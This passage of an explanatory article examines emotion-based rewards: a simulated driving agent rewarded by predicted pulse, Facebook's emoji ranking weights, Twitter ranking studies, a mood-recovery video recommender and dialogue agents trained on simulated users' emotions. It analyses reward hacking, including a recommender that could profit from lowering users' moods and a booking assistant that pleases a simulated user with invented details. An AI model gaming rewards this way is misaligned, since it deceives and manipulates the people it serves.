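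The quality of the predictions makes this a real possibility. The errors below are root-mean-square errors on the last quarter of each drive, which the researchers held out of training.

| Driver | Stress reported afterwards | Network's error | Error of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lot | 0.189 | 0.339 |
| 2 | A lot | 0.100 | 0.370 |
| 3 | A little | 0.102 | 0.336 |
| 4 | A little | 0.116 | 0.310 |

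The reported agents all used the network for driver 1, which had the highest error of the four networks. McDuff and Kapoor write that the others gave similar results.

Random guessing is also easy to beat, and the paper doesn't say how they drew the guesses. If they drew them evenly between 0 and 1, the guesses' own scatter accounts for 1/12 of the squared error. Removing it gives the error of someone who always answers 0.5:

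√(0.339² − 1/12) ≈ 0.18

That would be slightly better than the network's 0.189. If they drew the guesses from the driver's own pulse values, always predicting that driver's average would give an error of 0.339/√2 ≈ 0.24, and the network would be clearly better. So the network behind the main results may have predicted the pulse reasonably well, or no better than a constant.

### An affect weight that fades

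McDuff and Kapoor also tried a weight that shrinks during training. In episode N,

w = 1/N

In the first episode the agent is rewarded only for calm, in the second the reward is an even mix of calm and task reward, and by the tenth the affect weight is 0.1. Over 95 episodes, the weights add up to about 5.1, compared with 71 for a constant weight of 0.75. Yet in the speed task, the car with the decreasing weight had longer episodes than the car with the constant one. The researchers suggest that it learned to avoid crashes early in training, when it knew least about driving.

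The early rewards may matter for longer than the formula implies. A standard DQN stores past steps and learns from them again later, so a reward from the second episode can still be in use long after the weight has dropped.

Another advantage of fading the weight w is that the objective approaches the task reward alone as w approaches zero. With a constant weight, errors in the affect model would stay in the objective, and the predicted pulse is not a potential-based reward, the kind that Ng and colleagues proved leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Fading the weight gives a weaker guarantee than theirs, because an agent that has learned to sit still may not gather the experience it needs to learn to do otherwise. But it suits a designer who wants affect to guide early learning without making the car permanently overcautious.

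### Stress or distance from the wall?

McDuff and Kapoor asked themselves whether the network had merely learned to estimate the distance to the nearest wall. To find out, they trained another car in the speed task with the predicted pulse replaced by

1 − e^(−distance to wall)

The car trained on the predicted pulse earned more task reward and had longer episodes than the car trained on wall distance. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and stop at a crash, so reward for surviving longer is unlikely to explain the whole difference. This comparison is the best evidence that the network had learned something useful.

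The rival formula is crude, so the result is not strong evidence that the network had learned about feelings. If the distance is in metres, the formula's reward is 0.63 at one metre and 0.95 at three, and it hardly changes beyond that. At the same distance from a wall, a car creeping along beside it gets the same reward as a car heading straight at it. McDuff and Kapoor believe the network captures more of the context, such as the danger of rolling the car in a fast turn. If the network receives a single frame at a time, it can't measure speed directly, but it can distinguish a wall ahead from a wall alongside. Time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle ahead divided by the speed of approach, would have been a tougher comparison.

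A driver's feeling doesn't match the danger when the driver is relaxed next to a wall or tense on an open stretch. To find such moments, the researchers would have needed moment-to-moment reports of stress, like the players' arousal traces, but they asked only one question about it, after the drive. Scaling each driver's pulse to between 0 and 1 also removed most differences between people, as it did with the AGAIN traces.

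Even perfect pulse data would not fully solve this, because the network predicts from the view alone. It predicts the same pulse for the same picture, regardless of who is driving or what mood they are in, so any part of a driver's stress that isn't visible in the scene cannot enter the reward. McDuff and Kapoor describe the predicted pulse only as an indicator of situations that are correlated with high arousal.

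A network can also learn to predict stress from drivers' own reports. In *Predicting Driver Self-Reported Stress by Analyzing the Road Scene*, Bustos, Elhaouij and colleagues (2021) used video of nine people driving on real roads in and around Tunis. Their best network classified moments as low, medium or high stress with an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.33 by chance. They tested it each time on a driver it had not been trained on, which is harder than testing it on the last quarter of a session from a driver it had already seen. They preferred the self-reports to the bodily signals in the same dataset because the self-reports were cleaner.

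The labels were only partly self-reports. An experimenter in the back seat moved a slider during the drive, judging both how complex the scene was and how stressed the driver seemed, and the driver could correct the ratings afterwards on video. If a driver accepted them without much thought, they reflected the experimenter's judgment, so the network may have partly learned how an observer rates a busy street. Bustos and colleagues did not train a driving agent on the predictions, so it isn't known whether their labels would have made a better reward than a pulse signal.

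### How well the body agrees with the report

Bodily and reported arousal correlate moderately in some laboratory tasks and hardly at all in some studies of daily life, so it matters which of them a designer uses.

The evidence closest to the pulse sensor comes from *Exploration of Emotion Dynamics Sensing Using Trapezius EMG and Fingertip Temperature* (Sato and Kochiyama, 2022). Thirty people watched film clips, then watched them again while rating their arousal from moment to moment. As rated arousal rose, fingertips cooled and skin conductance increased. A cooling fingertip and a shrinking pulse both reflect less blood in the finger, so this gives some support to McDuff and Kapoor's choice. But the participants sat still in a room kept within one degree of 24°C, and the researchers don't know whether the result would hold in hotter or colder places.

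Other laboratory studies indicate how strong the link is. In *The ‘Threat of Scream’ paradigm*, an experiment on sustained anxiety, the correlation between skin conductance and reported anxiety averaged 0.21 within each person, which, when squared, means the two shared about 4% of their variation. *A new paradigm to induce mental stress* describes a test in which people learn that they have to sing. Skin conductance rose in all 20 people with usable recordings, and those with larger rises tended to report more stress (a correlation of 0.50). The correlation for heart rate was 0.26, too low to distinguish from chance in such a small group.

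People also differ widely around the average. *Social Antecedents to the Development of Interoception* reports correlations between skin conductance and negative emotion for individual young participants that range from −0.84 to 1.0. Each was calculated from only five stages of an experiment, so much of the spread is probably noise.

The agreement is worse in daily life. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* (Vaessen, Rintala and colleagues, 2021) collected 135 analyses from 36 studies. Only 35% of the analyses found a significant or nearly significant link in the expected direction. That is well above chance, so there is some connection, but not one to rely on in any single study. The paper also cites experiments in which suppressing the autonomic nervous system, which controls these bodily responses, did not change the stress people reported.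 A later review of 104 studies, summarised in *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults*, found positive links in about half.

In the largest single test, *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025), students wore a Garmin watch for 85 days and rated the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7 four times a day. For the 730 students with enough data, a one-point increase in reported stress went with a half-point increase on the watch's 100-point stress scale. In standard deviations, the association was 0.026. It also varied between students. If the variation follows a bell curve, the watch's score fell for roughly a third of them when they felt more stressed.

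Some of this mismatch is probably specific to the product. Garmin's formula is secret, and about 57% of the scores were in the range Garmin labels as rest. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the company may want to avoid telling users too often that they are stressed. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), plain heart rate tracked reported stress better than Garmin's score did. The reports were also limited, because they came from a single question and most students reported little stress most of the time. Eiko Fried, one of the smartwatch researchers, gives a more basic reason for the mismatch in Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025), which is that the heart also beats faster when a person is excited.

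Bodily signals can conflict. *Understanding the Effects of Interaction on Emotional Experiences in VR* (2026) compared virtual-reality scenes with and without interaction. With interaction, people's heart rates were lower, which suggests less arousal, but their skin conductance spiked more often and more strongly, which suggests more. An agent rewarded for low arousal would learn to prefer the interactive scenes if arousal were measured by heart rate, and the non-interactive ones if it were measured by skin conductance.

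Researchers also can't simply ask people to report their feelings while recording their bodies, because asking can change the body's response. In *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, an experiment with a stressful maths task, angry participants' blood vessels narrowed when they were asked about their emotions but widened when they weren't. A finger pulse sensor detects this narrowing.

Bodily signals may match reported stress better in driving than in a student's ordinary day. Bustos and colleagues describe an earlier study by Healey and Picard in which both rose from a parked car to a motorway to busy city streets. Those settings differ greatly, whereas the simulated car has to choose between neighbouring moments in a single maze.

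The weak agreement is a problem if the car is meant to keep its passengers at ease. A correlation of 0.21 suggests that if an agent reduced someone's skin conductance by one standard deviation, their anxiety would fall by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, provided the relation still holds when an agent causes the change. It does little harm if the car only has to avoid walls, because the researchers can count collisions without knowing whether anyone felt afraid.

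### Rewards from brain signals

A brain signal can be more specific than a pulse. When people see something go wrong, their brains produce a brief electrical response called an error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can record. This response indicates that the person noticed an error, and noticing an error is closer to making a judgement than to having a feeling such as fear.

In July 2025, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this signal to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without touching four obstacles. A classifier estimated the probability p that a stretch of brain activity contained an error response, and the agent received 1 − p on top of its task reward. The researchers compared this with a sparse reward, for success and collisions only, and with a dense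 reward that also measured how closely the arm followed an ideal path. In the last third of training, the success rates were:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 |
| Sparse plus brain signal | 0.39 |
| Dense, designed by hand | 0.54 |

They also tried three weights on the brain signal. The agent improved only gradually at 0.1, did better at 0.4, and learned fastest and reached the highest return at 0.7. The default was 0.1, so the main results apparently come from the weakest of the three settings.

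While training their simulated robot arm, Kim and colleagues replayed brain recordings from a public dataset by Ehrlich and Cheng, who had recorded 12 people watching a different robot make mistakes. No one watched the simulated arm itself. The recordings could therefore give the agent information about its own movements only if some rule selected an error recording when the arm did something wrong. Kim and colleagues do not describe such a rule. If there was one, it already defined what counts as a mistake, and the brain recordings only added noise.

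On that reading, the experiment shows that an agent can learn from a noisy error signal, since the agents learned from a classifier that was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people. A high weight would partly make up for random errors, as it would with the arousal labels. The experiment did not test whether people's responses to this robot would have trained it, and Kim and colleagues name live recording as future work.

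They also suggest increasing the weight on human feedback during training, the opposite of McDuff and Kapoor's approach. Starting low would let the agent explore freely at first. A rising weight makes sense if the human signal contains something the task reward lacks, such as how much clearance people want around a glass bottle. It also means that errors in the signal have the most effect at the end of training, when the agent settles on its final behaviour.

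### The EU rule on inferring emotions

An employer or a school could use similar sensors to infer how its staff or students feel. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI systems to infer emotions from biometric data, including bodily signals such as a pulse, in workplaces and educational institutions. There is an exception for medical or safety reasons, which a delivery company would need to show if it scored its drivers' moods from their pulses. Physical states such as pain or fatigue do not count as emotions under the Act, so the ban does not cover a system that detects a tired lorry driver. It would not cover the simulated car either, because the car's reward comes from a picture of the road and nobody's body is monitored while it drives.

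## Emoji reactions and reported mood in social media ranking

The simulated car learned from four drivers who were never its passengers, but people who react to social media posts also see what the ranking picks next, so the ranking can change the feelings it relies on. In 2016, Facebook let users report these feelings by adding five emoji to the "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017, its ranking program counted each emoji reaction as five likes.

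The company kept its weights secret, but they became public through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, describes how the weights changed.

### Five likes for any emotion

Facebook's program gives a score to every post a user might see and puts the highest scores at the top of the feed. Such scores are typically built around a weighted sum of predictions, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, who wrote up a workshop with staff from seven platforms:

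score = a × P(like) + b × P(love) + c × P(angry) + …

P(like) is the estimated probability that this user will like this post, and a, b and c are weights.

This is a weighted ranking objective, not necessarily reinforcement learning. Facebook's engineers set the weights by hand, and a program can sort posts by score without learning a policy by trial and error. But the score works much like a mixed reward, because it determines what the system does, whatever the engineers meant by the weights. People's responses to the ranking also affect what it shows later. Readers' reactions become data for later predictions, and publishers notice which posts spread and write more like them.

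Facebook gave emoji reactions a high weight because people were posting and talking to each other less, and staff reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than a like and showed that a post had made a stronger impression. In public, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Other interactions could count for more than reactions, up to 30 likes for a reply and up to 600 for a live video. Even a comment with just a full stop counted for 15 likes, so people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

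Some employees saw the problem early. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes one who asked whether the new weights would put more controversial posts than agreeable ones in the feed.

### Two posts under four sets of weights

Suppose the program predicts that for every 100 readers, a family photo will get 20 likes and 2 loves, and a post that insults a political party will get 4 likes and 8 angry reactions. The table shows each post's score under the weights Facebook used at different times.

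| Date | Love | Angry | Family photo | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 44 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 28 | 36 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 23 | 16 |
| From September 2020 | 2 | 0 | 24 | 4 |

Under the 2017 weights, the insulting post ranks above the photo, although only 12 people react to it and 22 react to the photo. If all emotions share one weight, the two posts tie when an emoji counts as about 2.7 likes. At higher weights, the insulting post ranks first because its few strong reactions outweigh the photo's many mild ones.

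The formula would also give 44 points to a post with 4 likes and 8 loves. Like a reward that measures arousal but not valence, it rewards strong feeling of any kind. A publisher who wants to reach more people can try to write something that readers will love or that will make them furious, and fury may well be easier to produce.

Two critics objected that the Post's story gave anger too much prominence. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the headline singled out one of five emoji that all had the same weight, and Reason pointed out that people used "love" far more often. Figures from 2020 support their objection. Each week, users clicked "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points per emoji, "angry" would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three reactions.

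But a feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions are concentrated on some of them. In the example, they account for 40 of the insulting post's 44 points. So a reaction that is rare across the whole site can still determine which political posts people see.

### Anger's weight goes to zero

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts with political or health misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. That April the company introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate amount of anger. The documents don't show how widely the company used it.

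Demotion didn't work on posts with extremely high scores. It could halve a post's score, which was enough for the average post, with a score of a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and the few posts that reached a billion stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

In July 2019, staff proposed cutting the value of several emoji to that of a like or to zero. Facebook planned to do this worldwide but dropped the plan at the last minute. An employee later wrote that the company had chosen caution because it did not want to distinguish between emotions. Facebook changed its mind in 2020, after further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their posts. It first cut all the emoji to 1.5 likes, then in September set anger to zero and raised love and sad to two likes.

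After that, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Facebook spokesperson Dani Lever told Merrill and Oremus in October 2021 that anger's weight was still zero. She said the company was also working to reduce the reach of posts that create negative experiences, including those with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

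The change in anger's weight may not explain all of the improvement, because Facebook changed other signals at the same time and stopped counting single-character comments. The lack of any effect on activity is not very surprising, since anger had supplied so few of the total points. Activity can also take a long time to respond. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer quality checks. After a month they viewed about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active.

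The angry clicks were probably sincere, so the main fault was in the objective rather than the labels. The objective counted every strong feeling as a wish for more of the same. Mark Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to click "angry" to signal dislike, and anyone who followed that advice would have seen more of what they disliked.

Giving pleasant emoji a positive weight and unpleasant ones a negative weight would not have fixed this either. "Haha" and "wow" were also more common on toxic posts and misinformation. "Sad", which staff called "sorry", was among the safer reactions, perhaps because people use it to offer sympathy. Facebook needed to know whether people wanted to see such posts, which emoji reactions don't measure.

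### How Twitter's ranking made people feel

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and other researchers outside Twitter surveyed 806 of its American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed.

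Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, without being told which list each tweet came from. For each tweet, they reported how angry, sad, anxious and happy it made them feel, from "not at all" to "extremely", and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They could take part up to four times, and the study collected 1,730 usable sets of answers.

The ranked tweets made people feel more of all four emotions than the most recent tweets did. Anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations, happiness and anxiety by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less of the other three, because they assumed that platforms keep users by making them feel good. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that failed.

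For political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.37 standard deviations and the other three feelings barely changed. The ranking also chose tweets that were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents after reading them (0.17).

People wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06), and they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (0.18). But their average answer for ranked political tweets was still positive. In the supplement to the preprint of the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), it is 0.47 on a scale where "no" is −1, "indifferent" is 0 and "yes" is 1, compared with 0.52 for recent political tweets.

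The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had agreed to install a browser extension. The study measured feelings immediately after each tweet. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months, so the effects in their own study may fade.

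A heavy weight on replies could be part of the cause. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that the company, now called X, has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in their feeds. The available posts from accounts they followed tended to match the users' values (a correlation of 0.30), but those that the ranking favoured tended to go against them (−0.15).

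Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people reply to posts they object to, and the program then shows them more of these posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, who replied to posts slightly at odds with their own values. However, the data on personal engagement cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and the researchers say the loop still needs a causal test.

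### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on people's answers. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 that person had rated, and broke ties at random. In a second version, they subtracted half a point from the rating of any tweet hostile to the other political side. Because answers are a whole point apart, this penalty mostly breaks ties and doesn't move a tweet that someone wanted below one they were indifferent to.

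The table gives the average answers from the supplement. Feelings run from 0 to 4.

| | Most recent | Twitter's ranking | Most wanted | Most wanted, hostility breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Happiness | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Wanted (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The higher values in the last row follow from the method, because the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers they then averaged. The changes in anger and happiness are more informative, but people who had just said a tweet made them happy may have been more likely to say they wanted more like it.

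The most-wanted feed still made people slightly angrier than the most recent tweets did. People evidently want to see some things that anger them, such as news of an injustice. A ranking that minimised anger would hide those posts, even from people who asked for them.

Ranking by preference also made the feed less partisan, mainly by showing fewer tweets from the other side. It removed hostility towards the reader's own side but not towards opponents. About 33% of its political tweets were hostile to the reader's opponents, compared with 34% in Twitter's ranking. In the tie-breaking version, the share fell to 17%, and people wanted the tweets just as much.

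That version works because there were only three possible answers, so many tweets had the same score and could be ordered by a second objective without compromising the first. A platform that ranks by finely graded predictions would have almost no ties, so it would have to decide how much predicted preference to give up for less hostility.

Nobody used either feed, and half of the tweets in the pool had been selected for engagement. A field experiment announced by Northwestern University (2026) comes closer to real use. Over two months and about 20 million posts, it compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that ranked very frequent posters and probably toxic posts lower. It also included weekly surveys. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content, as intended, and people still enjoyed the platform.

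### Who answers the survey

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used survey answers in ranking. They ask some users about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time, and train a program to predict how everyone else would answer. The prediction then goes into the weighted sum alongside predicted clicks and likes.

These surveys correct a bias in the other signals. A small share of users produces most of the likes and comments, and a few people use controls such as "show less" much more than others do. The platform can survey a random sample of users, but it can't control who answers. People who are bored, in a hurry or about to close the app in annoyance may be the least likely to respond. If so, the program learns mostly from more patient and contented users and applies their answers to everyone.

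The predictions are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers. If both sets of answers are roughly normally distributed, choosing the best of ten posts by predicted answer gives a post about 0.3 standard deviations better than average, while choosing by real answer would give one about 1.5 standard deviations better. Several platforms found that the same program worked better for some users or subjects than for others. As with the arousal labels, such noise lowers the survey term's effective weight.

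A company might prefer to ask how people feel about their lives or the platform as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how often users say they have experienced harassment, for example, but seldom change well-being or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. Companies usually decide whether to launch a feature after an experiment lasting one or two weeks, and over that period a reward based on general well-being would be mostly noise.

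### A recommender with a bonus for recovery

A proposal from November 2025 does use reinforcement learning and puts mood in the reward. In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) describe a video recommender with two parts. On ordinary days, a standard prediction model picks the video that the user is most likely to watch. After three or more days in a row of mostly negative or neutral mood, a reinforcement-learning agent takes over and tries to improve the user's mood. The agent uses a simpler form of the Q-learning that trained the simulated car. Its reward is

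reward = engagement + α × recovery + β × causal bonus

The engagement term comes from signals such as watch time and scrolling, compressed so that very long sessions don't dominate. The recovery term is 1 if the user moves from a negative mood to a neutral or positive one, and 0 otherwise. The causal bonus, with a weight β of 0.5, rewards improvement in behaviour that a statistical analysis had linked to the next day's mood. Jain and colleagues give no value for the recovery weight (their list of settings uses the symbol α for the learning rate instead), so readers can't work out what share of the reward depends on mood.

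Jain and colleagues simulated 1,000 users over 30 days, and no live users tried the system. They sorted each day's activity into five clusters and then named them. They called days with a lot of interaction and steady viewing "happy", bursts of likes and shares "excited", passive use "disappointed", a lot of scrolling with little watching "stressed", and no activity "churned", meaning that the user had left.

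No real or simulated user reported a mood. A second program predicted the labels with 98.3% accuracy, but the labels were made from the same kind of activity data it took as input, so its accuracy doesn't show that it can detect feelings. The labels also make the recovery term partly reward engagement a second time. A user who goes from scrolling past videos to watching and liking them counts as having recovered from stress, so the agent earns reward for both the watching and the supposed recovery. But a real user might watch and comment for hours because they were upset.

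In the simulation, the full system cut the average number of negative days from 5.2 to 2.1 and reduced engagement reward by 2.25%. A test of the separate reward terms casts doubt on whether they explain these results. In that test, the full system had 14.98 negative days, which is hard to reconcile with the 2.1 reported earlier. Removing the emotion term raised negative days only to 15.45, and recovery became slightly faster, at 7.74 days instead of 7.82, although the paper describes it as slower. Removing the engagement term left engagement unchanged.

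### Could the bonus reward a bad mood?

The recovery bonus rewards an improvement in mood but does not penalize a decline, so in principle an agent could get more reward by letting a user's mood fall and then lifting it. The table compares two days that both start and end in a good mood, using Jain and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95. The shaping column uses Ng and colleagues' potential-based formula, with a potential of 1 for a good mood and 0 for a bad one.

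| | Recovery bonus | Shaping reward | 1 point per good day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood stays good | 0 | −0.0975 | 1.95 |
| Mood falls, then recovers | 0.95 | −0.0975 | 0.95 |

Only the recovery bonus favours the fall in mood. The Affectively game agents had the same fault, since they could repeatedly collect reward for rising arousal, but here a person would have to feel bad each time.

The three-day rule gives the agent little chance to spoil a good mood itself, because the agent takes over only when the user's mood is already low, and a good day breaks the run of low days. But a neutral day counts both as a recovery for the bonus and as a low day for the switch. The agent can move a user from stressed to neutral, let them slip back, and repeat this without losing control. Over 30 days that would bring 15 bonuses, worth about 8.1 after discounting. Making the user happy at once would bring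 one bonus, worth 1, and hand control back to the other model.

Jain and colleagues' results show no sign that the agent did this. Day-to-day variation in mood fell by 37.8%, and the share of users who swung repeatedly between strong positive and strong negative moods fell from 57.5% to 0.4%. The second measure would miss a cycle between stressed and neutral, but the first should pick up at least some of it. The simulated users' moods may not have responded to videos in a way that made the cycle possible, but real people's moods might.

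The two-part design has a similar problem even if the agent never learns to cycle. The ordinary model maximises the chance that someone watches the next video, with no penalty for making them miserable. If it makes them miserable, the agent takes over and receives a bonus for improving their mood. More drops in mood create more chances for recovery, so a company that counted recoveries could report better numbers for a feed that upset more people.

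Subtracting a point for every fall in mood would remove most of the incentive, and full potential-based shaping would remove all of it. But such shaping can't change which policy is best, so a designer who wants mood to affect the final recommendations could instead give a point for every good day, which doesn't reward a fall. This would require a better measure of mood than activity clusters, such as private reports from a random sample of users, including those who have stopped using the app. It would also require a comparison group with an ordinary feed, because many people feel better after three bad days whatever they watch.

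## Dialogue systems trained on the emotions of simulated users

Training a chatbot on users' reports of how its replies made them feel takes far more reports than people are likely to give. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained an emotional-support chatbot on 32 conversations per step for at least 350 steps, or about 11,000 conversations. At up to eight turns each, that makes as many as 90,000 reports of emotion. Collecting these from people would be slow and expensive, and the half-trained chatbot would upset many of those people.

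Developers often use a simulated user, which writes the user's messages and reports an emotion after every reply. It can also react to several replies at the same point in a conversation as if each were the only one, which a person who had already read the others could not do.

The resulting label is a prediction of what a person would report, like the output of the game agents' affect models, even though it looks like a self-report. A simulated user must also predict what the person would say next, so an early mistake can make the rest of the conversation unlike any that a real user would have.

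### A booking assistant

In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (July 2025), Feng, Lin and colleagues trained an assistant called LUSTER to look up and book restaurants, hotels, trains and the like. The results below are from a 2026 revision of the paper.

LUSTER starts from a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate human operators in 8,438 conversations from the EmoWOZ dataset, which labels each user message with one of seven emotions, such as satisfied, dissatisfied or abusive. Before each reply, LUSTER writes out its guess at the user's emotion, what the user is looking for and what the database contains. It then chooses an action and an emotional stance, such as apologetic or enthusiastic, and writes the reply.

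LUSTER is then trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated user called langEmoUS, which has a goal such as finding a Saturday train from Cambridge to Stansted Airport that leaves after 14:15. At each turn, LUSTER writes six replies, and langEmoUS answers each one with a message and an emotion. Positive emotions count as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1. The training program scores each reply against the other five, then picks one of the six at random to continue the conversation.

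The simulator, langEmoUS, is only moderately accurate at predicting emotions. It scores 52.1% on macro F1, which gives all seven emotions equal weight. This is well above chance. The labels it predicts come from EmoWOZ, which added them to an existing collection of conversations, so they record how users seemed to annotators, not what users said they felt. LUSTER's affect reward is therefore a prediction of an observer's judgement.

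### Scoring replies against each other

The relative score of a reply is

relative score = (reply's value − group average) / group standard deviation

The table works this out for groups of four replies.

| Values of the four replies | Average | Standard deviation | Relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.71 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| +1, +1, +1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 |
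| +1, +1, +1, −1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | +0.58 three times, −1.73 |

In the first group, training makes the reply with +1 more likely and the reply with −1 less likely. In the second, every reply pleased the simulated user equally, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Feng and colleagues discard such groups, so the agent learns nothing about emotion from them.

This protects against differences in how easy users are to please, since a user who likes or dislikes every reply neither raises nor lowers the reward. The scores in each group add up to zero, so on average the agent gains nothing by steering a conversation into a particular mood. A reply that cheers up an unhappy user is scored only against other replies at the same moment, so the loophole in the social media recommender's recovery bonus does not arise.

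The score ignores how much the user's emotions differ between replies, though. In the last two rows, the reply that differs from the others gets the same penalty, although it left the user neutral in one case and unhappy in the other. The score also covers only the user's next message, so a reply that pleases the user now but causes trouble three turns later still gets the full score.

Comparing replies doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes either. Suppose a hotel is full. Three replies admit this and get a neutral reaction from the simulated user, while a fourth falsely claims to have booked a room and gets a delighted one. When the replies are scored against each other, the honest ones get −0.58 each and the false one gets +1.73.

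### How task success enters

The reward for success is meant to prevent this. A conversation earns 80 points if it meets the user's goal and loses 40 if it doesn't, and every turn before the end costs a point. Two further networks estimate the expected total, one from the current point in the conversation and the other for the specific action LUSTER chose. The difference between their estimates is the success score, and

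combined reward = relative emotion score + 0.1 × success score

If the two weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the affect weight w is about 0.91, but the success score is on a much larger scale. A reply that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points adds about 12 points to the expected total, or 1.2 after multiplying by 0.1. That is nearly as much as the best reply in the first row of the table earns for emotion, so the two rewards are much closer to balance than you would expect from the weight alone.

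Feng and colleagues tested each version in 3,000 simulated conversations and repeated the experiment with another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. Success is the share of conversations that met the user's goal, and sentiment is the average emotion value per turn.

| Training | Llama: success | Llama: sentiment | Phi: success | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no emotion labels | 54.4% | 0.327 | 47.2% | 0.299 |
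| Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| … then emotion reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| … then success reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| … then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With the emotion reward alone, the Llama version pleased the simulated user most but did the task worst. Its rate of omitted or invented details also rose, from 1.50% before reinforcement learning to 2.19%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the simulated user may react well even when a reply is incomplete or partly made up, as in the hotel example. The Phi version's success rate, however, rose under the same reward. The researchers suspect that training on emotion alone is unstable and that different models exploit the reward in different ways.

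The full system's success rate is 3.6 points above that of the plain Llama version, but most of the gain comes from the success reward. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the emotion reward, which adds 1.1 points of success for Llama and 0.4 for Phi. With 3,000 conversations per version, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one point. For Phi, sentiment was slightly lower with the emotion reward than without it. The evidence that a success reward limits the damage from an emotion reward is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an emotion reward helps with the task.

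### What real users reported

Feng and colleagues also had people on Mechanical Turk use three of the systems and report their own sentiment afterwards on a five-point scale. LUSTER averaged 4.22 in 99 conversations, the plain version 4.05 in 98, and EmoLoop, an older emotion-aware system, 3.86 in 86. Respectively, 91%, 88% and 83% of people said they had got everything they needed.

The ranking is encouraging, but Feng and colleagues mark LUSTER's lead as statistically significant only over EmoLoop, which has a different design. LUSTER's success rate is three points higher than the plain version's, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The plain version also had no reinforcement learning, so even a clear gap would not show which of the two rewards had caused it.

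People also behaved differently from the simulated user, which tends to write full, explicit requests. One participant opened with just "Train." With people, LUSTER asked clarifying questions in 73% of conversations, compared with 53% for the plain version. These questions can help when a request is vague, but in one conversation a user who already had the information wrote "ok cool thanks!" and LUSTER asked what day they would like to travel.

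The success rates are not comparable with the 58% in simulation, because people judged success themselves. Someone who has been assigned a goal and isn't actually travelling may never find out that a departure time was wrong. A convincing false answer pleases both real and simulated users, so real reports of feeling can have the same weakness as simulated ones.

### RLVER and the simulated friend

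RLVER's reward has no separate task term because cheering up the user is the task, so the affect weight is 1. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, built on SAGE, an earlier test of how well chatbots handle emotional conversations. SAGE's simulated user, the "Sentient Agent", is a language model with a written character, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. The standard version runs on DeepSeek-V3.

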